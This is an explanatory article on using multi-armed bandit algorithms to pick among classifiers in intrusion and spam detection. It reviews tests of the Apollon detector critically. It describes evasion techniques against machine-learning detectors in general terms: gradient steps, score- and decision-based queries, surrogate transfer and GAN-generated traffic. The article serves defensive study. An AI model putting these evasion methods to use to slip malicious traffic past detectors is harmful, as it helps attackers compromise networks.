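# Bandit selection among different classifiers as a defence against evasion attacks

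## What are evasion attacks, and why choose among several classifiers?

Bandit selection among classifiers is a defence for machine-learning security systems against people who disguise malicious inputs as harmless ones. The system keeps several trained classifiers, and a bandit algorithm picks which one labels each new input. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns only the result of the option it chose. This defence is meant to stop attackers from learning to beat a detector by never letting them know which one they face. Most of the direct evidence comes from network intrusion detection, but the underlying idea goes back to spam filtering.

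A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as benign and malicious. It learns a rule from labelled examples, then applies that rule to new inputs. The rule uses features, which are numbers that describe an input. In an intrusion detection system, the input is typically a flow, meaning the packets that two machines exchange over one connection, and the features include the flow's duration and the size of its packets.

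In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attacker does not change the classifier itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training.

In security work the disguise also has to leave the malicious thing in working order. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, write the attacker's goal as three conditions. If O is the detector's output, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, the attacker starts from a program X and looks for a program X′ such that

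O(X) = 1, O(X′) = 0 and check(X) = check(X′),

where check() tests what the program does.

Intruders, for example, often reach a target through a chain of hijacked machines. A detector called ESPRESSO looks for pairs of flows that belong to the same chain. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) tested it against traffic that an intruder had altered. Dummy packets alone had little effect on detection, but combining them with random delays greatly reduced it. When half of the packets arrived late, ESPRESSO's best true-positive rate (the share of relayed connections it found) dropped to 0.054. The intruder's commands still got through, but more slowly.

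An evasion attack must still work after it has been altered, which rules out many methods from image recognition, where an attacker can change any pixel by any amount. NIST notes that such methods, applied directly to network data, tend to produce traffic that could not exist. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes one way round this, a framework called PANDA that turns packet sequences into greyscale images, attacks the images and converts them back. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Researchers cited by NIST found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring the page images.

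### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal parameters. For a neural network that means the attacker can compute the gradient, which tells how much the classifier's error would grow with a small change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the worst direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the error on input x with true label y, and ε sets the size of the step. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

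A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the system and see what it returns. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can change one feature at a time and estimate the gradient from the changes in the score, without seeing the model. NIST calls these score-based attacks. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start with an input that passes and move it along the boundary between the two labels, towards the input they want to get past the system. These are decision-based attacks, and recent ones usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attackers fall between black-box and white-box attackers. They may, for example, know which features the detector uses or have data similar to its training set.

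Real attackers do this kind of probing. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, cite a finding that many malware authors upload their programs to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep editing them until no scanner flags them. As *Morphence-2.0* (2022) points out, an attack that succeeds once against a fixed classifier will keep succeeding.

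The attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a surrogate, a private stand-in for the target, and running a white-box attack on it. The resulting example may also fool the real target. This is called transfer: an example built for one classifier succeeds against another. Transfer is the main threat to any defence that relies on having several classifiers. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including that a selector exists, and designs the attack for it.

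### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 flows, of which 170 are malicious, the same proportion as in CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated network traffic. The counts of right and wrong labels in this example are invented.

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 120 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 170 |
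| Benign flows | 30 (false positives, FP) | 800 (true negatives, TN) | 830 |

The four usual measures, as Paya, Arroni and colleagues (2024), in *Apollon*, define them for a bandit-based intrusion detector of that name, come out as follows:

- Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right: (TP + TN) / all = 920 / 1,000 = 92%.
- Detection rate, the share of malicious flows labelled malicious: TP / (TP + FN) = 120 / 170 ≈ 71%.
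- Precision, the share of alarms that are justified: TP / (TP + FP) = 120 / 150 = 80%.
- F1, which combines precision and detection rate: 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate) = 0.75.

So a detector with 92% accuracy can miss nearly a third of the attacks. A program that labelled every flow benign would detect no attacks and still be 83% accurate. In one of Paya and colleagues' tests on ordinary traffic, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) had an accuracy of 95.9% but a detection rate of only 60.1%.

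Class imbalance can also distort scores when attacks outnumber benign records. The CIC-DDoS-2019 collection holds 50,006,249 attack records and 56,863 benign ones. A program that called everything malicious would score 99.9% on accuracy, precision and F1, with a perfect detection rate, but it would block every legitimate user. F1 is often recommended for imbalanced data, but it ignores true negatives, so it helps only when the malicious class is the rare one. If a test set contains only attacks, accuracy and detection rate are equal because there are no benign flows to classify.

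### One classifier, a vote or a selector

Several classifiers trained for one system form a pool. The pool is heterogeneous if its members are of different kinds, such as tree ensembles, linear models and neural networks. The system's owner can deploy only the best member, take a majority vote of all members on each input, or use a selector to choose which member labels each input.

A vote among several classifiers is harder to evade than a single model, but it is just as predictable. Rashid and Such call voting a static defence because the same input always gets the same label. An attacker can therefore probe the vote as if it were one large classifier. The classifiers may also be less varied than they seem. Yang and Chen trained a random forest, a vote of 100 decision trees, on a spam collection with 57 features, and nine of those features each appeared in at least 80% of the trees. A spammer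 who altered those nine would affect most of the trees at once.

In the paper's worked example, a spammer tries to get one email past a filter built from three small decision trees. If the filter uses a single tree, the spammer only has to change one feature, the frequency of dollar signs. If it takes a majority vote of the three, the spammer has to make two changes. If it instead draws two trees at the time of use and passes the email only when both call it clean, some draws require three changes. Part of that last gain comes from requiring both trees to agree, which will also stop more legitimate mail.

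Whether a majority vote or a random selector defends better depends on how many classifiers an attack fools. Suppose there are three classifiers and the selector picks each with equal probability. An adversarial example that fools only one of them never beats the vote but gets past the selector a third of the time. An example that fools two always beats the vote but gets past the selector only two-thirds of the time. Random selection therefore makes the worst case less severe, but it lets through some attacks that a vote would have stopped.

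### The case for a selector

Three separate reasons speak for letting a selector choose, and they do not stand or fall together.

One reason to choose among several classifiers is uncertainty, to which Paya and colleagues attribute Apollon's results under attack. An attacker who cannot tell which classifier will respond has no fixed model to copy or probe. Two queries may go to two different models, and the difference between their scores is then a poor guide to the slope of either. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) first treated the idea formally, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. In their example, an attacker gains 5 from each malicious input that gets through, and two filters are equally likely to be in use. The attacker loses 3 by making a small change, which beats only the laxer filter, or 6 by making a larger one, which beats both. An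 attacker who knows that the lax filter is running makes the small change and nets 2. One who does not know expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the small change and 5 − 6 = −1 from the large one, so it is better to leave the input unchanged, and the filter catches it.

They then tried this on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They prepared 100 different weightings of the rules and let a simulated spammer respond. With no manipulation, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. The filter missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weighting was in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew all 100 weightings but not which one was running. The simulated spammer lowered rule scores directly instead of rewriting messages, so the figures reflect a model of spamming more than real spam.

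Randomness nearly halves the misses, but this benefit depends on the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker's gain in the small example rises from 5 to 10, the large change nets 4 and the small one an expected 2. The attacker then makes the large change, which beats both filters, so the randomness doesn't help the defender. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes much the same objection to an earlier scheme that drew at random from three to six models known to the attacker. It argues that the scheme relies only on the attacker not knowing which model is in use, and that one adversarial example might mislead them all.

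The next reason is adaptation, which Paya and colleagues give as their main reason for preferring a bandit to a traditional ensemble. A bandit algorithm tracks how often each classifier is right and sends more traffic to those that do well. If an attack starts to defeat one classifier, its record worsens and the selector sends more traffic to the others. This works only if the system receives feedback soon enough about which labels were wrong. Adaptation can also reduce the attacker's uncertainty, because a selector that sends nearly everything to the classifier it has learned is best becomes easy to predict.

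The remaining reason is that different classifiers fail on different inputs. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) argues that this happens because tree-based models divide the inputs into blocks with constant output, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Attacks tuned to smooth models, such as neural networks, do not transfer reliably to tree-based ones. This argument does not cover decision-based attacks, which do not need gradients.

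Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, put a number on this property, under the name differential immunity. For each attack, take the highest and the lowest percentage of inputs on which it fools any member, and compute

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1).

The pool's score is the smallest value over all attacks, and it lies between 0 and 1. The attacks targeted three kinds of neural network that read handwritten digits. The attack built for a convolutional network fooled that network on 88% of images and the other two on 64% each, so the pool scores only about 0.29. The attack built for a recurrent network was more selective, fooling its own target on 90% of images and the convolutional network on 25%. Switching between classifiers would have helped much more if every attack had been that selective.

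### From random filters to bandits

Biggio and colleagues took the idea of randomising the boundary from a 2006 paper by Barreno and others on whether machine learning can be secure. Attackers already used randomness. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Biggio, Pillai and Roli, 2017) points out that malware writers scramble their code with random strings to hide known exploits.

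Computer security researchers had meanwhile developed a similar idea called moving-target defence, which means repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker learns goes out of date. A typical use is shuffling network addresses. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea's roots to fault-tolerant computing in the 1970s and its rise as a research field to 2009, when a US federal research programme took it up.

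Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, defended spam and malware detection by switching among several classifiers. They split the features at random into groups and trained one classifier on each group. They proved that switching uniformly at random is optimal if the attacker adapts well or if the classifiers are equally good, and nearly optimal if those conditions hold only roughly.

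Classifiers in a real pool can differ widely in accuracy. The five that Paya and colleagues trained on CIC-IDS-2017 had accuracies of 99.96% (random forest), 99.80% (decision tree), 97.66% (a small neural network), 95.16% (logistic regression) and 66.94% (naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model). Choosing each classifier equally often would make the defence less predictable, but average accuracy on ordinary traffic would be 91.9%, about eight percentage points below the random forest alone. Sengupta and colleagues found that uniform switching could also leave a system less secure than a single network, so they used game theory to compute unequal probabilities. That calculation needs a table, prepared in advance, of how well every known attack works on every classifier.

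A bandit needs no such table because it estimates from experience how well each classifier performs. Paya and colleagues used a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling for Apollon, and *IDS-Anta* (2024) built the same algorithm into an open-source intrusion detector. *SHIELD-IDS* later extended this work to a pool of six classifiers, adding two gradient-boosted tree models and filters that screen inputs before classification.

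## How does a bandit algorithm decide which classifier answers?

Apollon and IDS-Anta use Thompson sampling, one solution to the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits" in American slang), does not know how often each one pays out, and must decide which to play next. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), Thompson was interested in clinical trials in 1933, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works.

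In a security system, each arm is a classifier or a fixed combination of classifiers, such as a vote of three. The chosen arm labels an input. When feedback shows whether the label was right, the system records a reward for that arm, usually 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one.

The choice of reward matters because giving the bandit 1 for every correct label optimises for accuracy rather than a high detection rate. *Adaptive Multi-Arm Bandit Framework for Detecting Network Intrusions in Real Time* (Chen, 2025) instead used each classifier's F1 score on a separate validation set, which gives more weight to missed attacks.

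The system has to learn which classifiers are most accurate while it is already using them to judge traffic. Suppose a new classifier gets its first two flows wrong. That may be bad luck, but a system that never uses the classifier again cannot collect the results that would show this. On the other hand, every flow sent to a weak classifier is one that a better classifier could have judged. Using the classifier with the best record is called exploitation, and trying the others to learn more about them is called exploration.

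Unlike a gambler, who cannot know what the other slot machines would have paid, a system that learns a flow's true label can run its other classifiers on the same flow and see which would have been right. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats this case separately, as learning with full feedback. Running them all takes more computing time, but each label then yields a result for every classifier in the pool.

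Regret measures what the learning costs. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, write the expected regret over T inputs as

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[kᵢ(T)],

where Δᵢ is the gap between the success rate of arm i and that of the best arm, and E[kᵢ(T)] is the expected number of times the algorithm picks arm i. Take the five classifiers that Paya and colleagues trained. The gaps to the random forest are 0.0016 for the decision tree, 0.0230 for the neural network, 0.0480 for logistic regression and 0.3302 for naive Bayes. A selector that used all five equally often would send 2,000 of every 10,000 flows to each, and its regret would be 2,000 × 0.4028, or about 806 extra wrong labels. Naive Bayes alone accounts for 660 of them.

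### Thompson sampling, step by step

The algorithm keeps two counts for each arm, successes S and failures F, which both start at zero. For every input it does the following:

1. For each arm, draw a random number from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
2. Let the arm with the highest draw label the input.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Add 1 to that arm's S if the label was right, or to its F if it was wrong. Leave the other arms' counts alone.

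A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Here it shows how plausible each success rate is, given the arm's record. With no record the curve is flat, because all rates are equally plausible. As the record grows, the curve narrows around the observed rate. Its mean is (S + 1) / (S + F + 2). The draw in the first step is a guess at the arm's success rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against the common mistake of reading it as a simulation of a single right or wrong answer.

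Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, have each judged 100 inputs. The draws in the last column are invented but typical of the distributions.

| Classifier | Right / wrong | Distribution | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.871 |
| B | 85 / 15 | Beta(86, 16) | 0.843 | 0.036 | 0.885 |
| C | 60 / 40 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.598 | 0.048 | 0.634 |

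B has the highest draw, so B labels the input even though A has the better record. If B is right, its record becomes 86/15 and its mean rises to 0.845. If B is wrong, its record becomes 85/16 and its mean falls to 0.835.

B beats A in about 15% of draws because the gap between their means, 0.049, is about as large as the usual random variation in the difference between their draws. C is much further behind and beats A in only about three of every 10 million draws. An attacker who always guessed A would therefore be right in about 85% of rounds. B would answer nearly all the rest, so in practice the attacker faces only two of the three classifiers.

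A weaker classifier also wins less often as evidence builds up. With records ten times as long and the same success rates (900/100 for A and 850/150 for B), B would beat A in only about one round in 3,000. A newly added classifier has no record, so its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it would beat A, at 90/10, in about 11% of rounds. The algorithm therefore tests new classifiers without needing a separate rule.

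Some rewards are fractions, such as an F1 score, but the counts only take whole successes and failures. Agrawal and Goyal therefore toss a weighted coin, so that a reward of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise. When several classifiers tie for the highest draw, Paya and colleagues have Apollon combine their outputs. But two draws from continuous distributions almost never coincide, so unless the program rounds its draws, a single classifier will answer practically every input.

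### Rules for fixed success rates

Thompson sampling, in this basic form, assumes that each arm has an unknown but fixed success rate. So do its two best-known rivals.

Epsilon-greedy picks the arm with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1 and the five classifiers above, the random picks would add about 81 wrong labels in every 10,000 flows for as long as the system ran. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs if ε shrinks at a suitable rate. To set that rate, the operator needs a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best. In their simulations, a well-tuned version almost always beat the other rules, but a badly tuned one quickly did worse.

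The same paper introduced UCB1, which is short for upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total,

average + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of inputs so far and nᵢ is how many of them arm i has judged. In the three-classifier example every arm has judged 100 of 300 inputs, so every arm gets the same bonus, 0.338. A scores 1.238 and B scores 1.188, and A answers. If A kept up its 90%, it would answer roughly the next 38 inputs, until its bonus had shrunk enough for B to overtake it.

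UCB1 involves no chance, so anyone who can reconstruct the record of past choices and rewards can work out which classifier comes next. That is harmless on a website that tests advertisements, but it undermines a defence that relies on uncertainty. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make the general point that an opponent can simulate a deterministic player's future choices and prepare a bad sequence before play begins.

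A cruder rule, explore-then-commit, tries every classifier a set number of times and then uses only the best performer, so an attacker faces one fixed classifier from then on. Fan (2026), in *A Mechanism-Level Comparison of ETC, UCB, and Thompson Sampling Under Finite-Horizon Constraints*, points out that the rule cannot correct a wrong choice later.

Chen compared several of these rules on CIC-IDS-2017, without any evasion attacks. Thompson sampling reached an F1 of 0.963 and epsilon-greedy 0.949, compared with 0.939 for picking at random and 0.950 for the random forest alone. The pool also included XGBoost, a strong boosted-tree model, but Chen gives no score for it alone, so the bandit may simply have found a better classifier than the forest.

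### Rules for a changing world

An evasion attack breaks the assumption of fixed rates. A classifier that was right 90% of the time last week may be wrong most of the time today, and the longer its record, the more slowly its mean reflects the change. In the example with 100 inputs each, six misses in a row would bring A's mean below B's. With records ten times as long, it would take 59.

One remedy is a sliding window, which counts only an arm's most recent results. Another is discounting, which lets old results fade. After each reward R, a discounting algorithm updates the arm's estimated value V by

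V ← V + c · (R − V),

where c lies between 0 and 1, and a larger c gives more weight to recent results. With c = 0.01, a value of 0.90 falls below 0.85 after six straight misses, however long the history before them. The drawback is that the estimates never settle. A short run of bad luck can push a good classifier aside, just as an attack would.

*MIDAS*, by Rendall, Mylonas and colleagues, uses this update in a detector for phishing and malware. Its bandit adjusts the confidence thresholds that determine when an input goes on to a second classifier, which requires more computation. The bandit was meant to reduce computation, and the paper does not test evasion.

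Exp3 does without success rates altogether. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for rewards that follow no statistical pattern and may come from an opponent. Each of the K arms has a weight w, which starts at 1, and the algorithm picks arm i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + γ / K.

If the chosen arm earns a reward x, the algorithm multiplies that arm's weight by exp(γx / (K · pᵢ)). Dividing by pᵢ, the arm's chance of selection, makes rewards count for more when the arm is rarely chosen, which corrects for its having fewer chances to earn them. With five classifiers and γ = 0.1, each starts with a 20% chance of selection, and one correct label raises a classifier's chance to 21.5%. No classifier's chance ever falls below γ / K, which is 2% here.

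With γ tuned to the number of inputs T, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most 2.63 · √(T · K · ln K) for any sequence of rewards. This bound is weak in the short run. For five classifiers and 10,000 inputs it is 746, only slightly below the regret of 806 for uniform selection in the earlier example. Over a million inputs it is about 7,460, less than 1% of the number of inputs. These are worst-case limits, and Exp3 may do much better on ordinary traffic.

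Exp4's performance is measured against strategies as well as single arms. A strategy is any rule that recommends arms for each input, such as tree models for short flows and the neural network for long ones. Exp4's regret against the best of N strategies grows in proportion to √(K · T · ln N), so going from 10 candidate strategies to 1,000 raises it by a factor of only about 1.7. In *Network Intrusion Detection for Smart Infrastructure using Multi-Armed Bandit based Reinforcement Learning*, Tariq, Baccour and colleagues (2022) compared Exp3, Exp4 and a version of UCB1 for changing rates as ways to tune the settings of a single anomaly detector. They aimed to improve its accuracy and did not test evasion.

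Exp4 is a contextual bandit algorithm, which means it uses the input to choose an arm. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes such algorithms as searching for a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context. Slivkins places them between the fixed-rate and opponent-set cases because success rates may change, but only in ways fully explained by something the system can observe. Apollon uses a simple version of this approach, sorting flows into clusters, training a separate copy of each classifier on each cluster, and keeping separate reward totals. This can improve accuracy, but an attacker controls many of the features that make up the context, so changing a flow may also change which classifier classifies it.

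### What a regret guarantee means

For two arms with fixed rates, Agrawal and Goyal proved that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than

ln T / Δ + 1 / Δ³,

up to a constant factor. The logarithm grows so slowly that regret per input tends to zero, which also limits how often the algorithm can pick the weaker arm. The formula gives little information when two arms are close. For the random forest and the decision tree, Δ is 0.0016 and 1 / Δ³ is about 244 million. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a second bound for K arms, in proportion to √(K · T · ln T), which does not depend on the gaps. For two such similar classifiers neither bound matters much, because using the wrong one every time would cost only 16 extra errors in 10,000 flows.

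Low regret does not guarantee robustness to evasion, because regret compares the bandit only with the best single classifier in its own pool. Suppose an attack works against every classifier in the pool, and the best one catches only 50 of 1,000 altered flows. A bandit that picks that classifier every time has zero regret but lets 950 malicious flows through.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret "ambiguous" when the attacker reacts to the selector, because regret takes the attacker's moves as given, although the attacker would have moved differently against a different selector. Suppose an attacker can beat either of two classifiers, but not both with the same flow. The attacker always targets the classifier that the bandit has recently favoured, and over a long run targets each half of the time. In hindsight, either classifier alone would have caught half of those flows,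 so a bandit that also caught half has zero regret. But if the owner had installed only one classifier, the attacker would have targeted it every time and it would have caught nothing. In this example, regret doesn't reflect any of the benefit of switching.

Game theory provides a more useful guarantee. Auer and colleagues proved that when a variant of Exp3 plays an unknown game repeatedly, its average reward approaches the game's minimax value, which is the most a player can secure against the worst possible opponent. In the long run, such a bandit can do about as well as a defender who picks classifiers with the probabilities that Sengupta and colleagues computed from their table of attacks, if the rewards it receives are genuine. But the minimax value depends on the pool of classifiers, and it is zero if one altered flow can fool them all.

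## What have tests of bandit selection under attack reported?

Few researchers have tested a detector that uses a bandit against attack tools, and Paya and colleagues have published the fullest results. Their detector, Apollon, caught far more disguised flows than any of its classifiers did alone, but it performed somewhat worse on ordinary traffic. It is much less clear that the bandit caused the improvement.

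### How Apollon works

In Apollon's pool of five classifiers, the random forest has 100 trees and the neural network has one hidden layer of 32 units. Paya and colleagues otherwise kept the default settings because they wanted a comparison with Apollon, not the best performance from each classifier.

Apollon forms its clusters with k-means, which places a set number of centres among the data and assigns each flow to the nearest one. These tests used two clusters, each with its own copy of every classifier, for ten models in all. In a sample log with three classifiers, one cluster holds 274,888 flows and the other 358,525. The clusters are meant to make the system harder to imitate, since an attacker has to work out which cluster a flow falls into as well as which classifier answers.

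When a new flow arrives, Apollon finds the cluster with the nearest centre and runs Thompson sampling among that cluster's five classifiers. If several classifiers tie for the highest draw, it combines their outputs by bagging.

Bagging normally means training many versions of a model on random resamples of the data and averaging their outputs. Apollon's classifiers are already trained by this point, so only the averaging applies. If the forest and the tree tie but disagree about the flow, a simple vote between them has no majority, and Paya and colleagues give no rule for that case.

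Apollon needs no adversarial examples in its training data. Its designers consider this a major advantage over adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training set and so depends on a good supply of them.

### Ordinary traffic

Paya and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and cut some of the data to fit. They used every file of CIC-IDS-2017 except Wednesday's, one day of its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, and all of CIC-DDoS-2019. To keep later traffic out of training, they trained on earlier flows in each of five rounds and tested on the next 2% of the dataset.

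| Collection | Accuracy, Apollon | Accuracy, random forest | F1, Apollon | F1, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 97.40% | 99.96% | 0.7699 | 0.9991 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 | 90.64% | 99.93% | 0.7303 | 0.9963 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 0.8521 | 0.9957 |

They conclude that Apollon preserves the basic function of an intrusion detector. Its accuracy was 97.4%, but it got 260 labels in 10,000 wrong, compared with 4 for the forest on the same traffic. The F1 comparison is even worse for Apollon. Its F1 of 0.7699 and reported detection rate of 94.2% imply a precision of about 65%, so roughly one in three of the alarms that somebody has to investigate would be false. The same calculation gives a precision of 99.9% for the forest.

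On CIC-IDS-2017, the bandit used the forest and the tree together for about 40% of its choices and the forest alone for 28%. If those two options made mistakes at their usual rates, the other 32% of choices were wrong about 8% of the time and accounted for nearly all of Apollon's errors. On CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, the bandit used the forest alone for 42% of its choices and the pair for about 27%. On CIC-DDoS-2019, it used the decision tree for 60%.

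The detection rates reported for ordinary traffic are hard to interpret as the share of attacks caught. On CIC-DDoS-2019, logistic regression has an accuracy of 99.7% and a detection rate of 79.3%. Attacks outnumber benign records in that dataset by almost 900 to 1, so a classifier that caught only 79.3% of attacks would have an accuracy of about 79%. The two figures would be consistent if "detection rate" meant the average of the share of malicious flows caught and the share of benign flows passed.

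Apollon's own row also suggests this, because its detection rate equals its AUC to four decimal places on all three collections. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious flow a higher score than a random benign one. For a detector that outputs only labels, AUC equals the average described above. If the clean detection rates are such averages, the 65% precision changes too, though the gap in F1 remains. On CIC-DDoS-2019, Apollon also has the lowest AUC of all, which contradicts the claim by Paya and colleagues that it can never do as badly as its worst member.

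### Three attacks on Apollon

Paya and colleagues attacked the models they had trained on CIC-IDS-2017. They left out white-box attacks as unrealistic and chose three attacks that use the system's outputs. All three altered real attack traffic in ways meant to keep the characteristics that make it work as an attack.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) is a score-based attack that estimates the slope of the error L by moving one feature up and down by a small amount h:

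slope ≈ [L(x + h) − L(x − h)] / 2h.

Apollon may use different classifiers to answer the two queries used to estimate a slope. If h is 0.01 and the classifiers' errors on the same flow differ by 0.1, this difference alone shifts the estimate by 5, which can easily be much larger than the real slope.

HopSkipJump is a decision-based attack that searches for the boundary by repeated halving, tests points around it to find a useful direction, and takes a step. One misleading answer during the halving gives the attack the wrong location for the boundary. If one answer in ten is misleading, a search of ten halvings gets no misleading answers only 35% of the time.

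The last attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces altered flows, and the detector's responses guide its training towards flows that the detector lets through. The attack follows an earlier one called IDSGAN and uses a Wasserstein GAN, which has a smoother training objective than a standard GAN.

| Traffic | Best single classifier's detection rate | Apollon's detection rate | Forest and tree chosen together | Forest chosen alone |
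|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 57.8% (decision tree) | 87.7% | 39% | 28% |
| HopSkipJump | 18.0% (logistic regression) | 52.6% | 36% | 33% |
| W-GAN | 0% (all five) | 42.5% | 48% | 20% |

HopSkipJump reduced the detection rate of the random forest, the neural network and naive Bayes to zero, and that of the decision tree to 1%. Logistic regression had the highest detection rate of these classifiers against HopSkipJump but the lowest against ZOO, at 4.2%. Apollon detected more malicious flows than any of them under every attack, though it still missed more than half under the GAN attack.

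### What the attack results measure

The detection rates in the table come from different sets of altered flows, because the attack tools built a new set to fool each target. Apollon's score of 52.6% against the forest's zero therefore does not show that Apollon detects the flows that get past a forest.

During the HopSkipJump test, the bandit selected the forest, alone or with the tree, for about 69% of inputs. If Apollon's examples had fooled the forest and the pair every time, and if the bandit chose for malicious flows as it did overall, Apollon could have caught at most 31%. It caught 52.6%. In the GAN test the maximum would have been 32%, and Apollon caught 42.5%. The forest had caught nothing when it was the target, but it must have recognised a good part of the flows aimed at Apollon, because the attack tools had built those flows poorly.

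That agrees with Paya and colleagues, who attribute the benefit to uncertainty about which model responds. The result covers only attackers who learn by querying Apollon and treat it as one fixed classifier. Paya and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a private random forest, builds examples against it and sends them to Apollon, or any attack designed around the selector.

The attacks were also short. ZOO and HopSkipJump ran for at most 100 iterations, and the GAN trained for 100 epochs, or passes through its training data. Paya and colleagues expect that longer attacks would do better, and they describe Apollon as a way to make attacks take more effort, which is a sensible aim. But they give no results for longer runs, so we can't tell how many more queries an attacker would need.

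#### Did the bandit adapt?

The tests do not show the bandit adapting, although adaptation was the main reason Paya and colleagues gave for using one. Apollon chose either the forest or the forest–tree pair 68% of the time on ordinary traffic, 67% under ZOO, 69% under HopSkipJump and 68% under the GAN. They attribute this to Apollon starting every experiment with the same distributions.

The same starting point would not keep the shares so steady if the bandit were learning quickly from the attacks. The shares on ordinary traffic are also odd. After thousands of clean flows with accurate feedback, a Thompson sampler should have almost stopped using the weaker classifiers, yet about a third of choices still went to options other than the forest or the forest–tree pair. When discussing computing requirements, Paya and colleagues write that Apollon "merely samples from pre-defined distributions"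 when it makes predictions. That conflicts with their algorithm, which updates an arm's record after every reward. If this description is right, learning was switched off during the tests, and Apollon in effect chose among classifiers at random with fixed, unequal probabilities.

#### Missing comparisons

Apollon differs from a single classifier by combining five kinds of model, separate copies for two clusters, random selection and, at least in its design, a bandit that learns. Paya and colleagues compare the whole system only with its individual members. A selector that picked all five classifiers equally often would have shown how much the bandit's learned preferences add to random selection. A majority vote would have shown how well the five classifiers work together without random selection, and a version without clusters would have shown how much the clusters contribute.

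The uniform selector matters most because HopSkipJump may have failed due to Apollon's inconsistent outputs. If so, picking classifiers uniformly at random, without a bandit, could make the outputs even more inconsistent.

Chen's comparison with uniform selection involved no evasion attacks. The bandit's main reported F1 score is 0.969, but the best of the three bandit algorithms in the next comparison scores 0.963, and Chen does not explain the difference. The abstract also lists a recurrent neural network in the pool of classifiers, but the main text instead lists k-nearest neighbours, a much simpler method that labels a flow based on the most similar training examples.

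Chen repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the results. Paya and colleagues fixed one seed, 42, so that others could reproduce their figures. But tests of a defence that relies on chance should also measure how much the results vary between runs.

#### Unexplained ties

On CIC-IDS-2017, the forest and the tree were selected together between 36% and 48% of the time, although exact ties between Beta draws should almost never happen.

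Rounding could explain the forest–tree combination. To two decimal places, the forest's accuracy of 0.9996 and the tree's 0.9980 both become 1.00, so a program that rounded its draws would find many ties between them. The combination might also be a separate arm, which the abstract's phrase "classifier or ensemble of classifiers" would allow, or the program may count draws as tied when they are merely close. The difference affects the defence because a forest–tree arm would behave like one more fixed classifier, whereas rounding would merge any two classifiers with similar records. The paper links to public code on GitHub, which should show which explanation is correct.

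#### The make-up of the test set

Paya and colleagues state that the attack tests contained only attack instances, which would make accuracy and detection rate equal. But under HopSkipJump, the random forest has an accuracy of 50.01% and a detection rate of zero. Since it detected no attacks, the labels it got right can only belong to benign flows.

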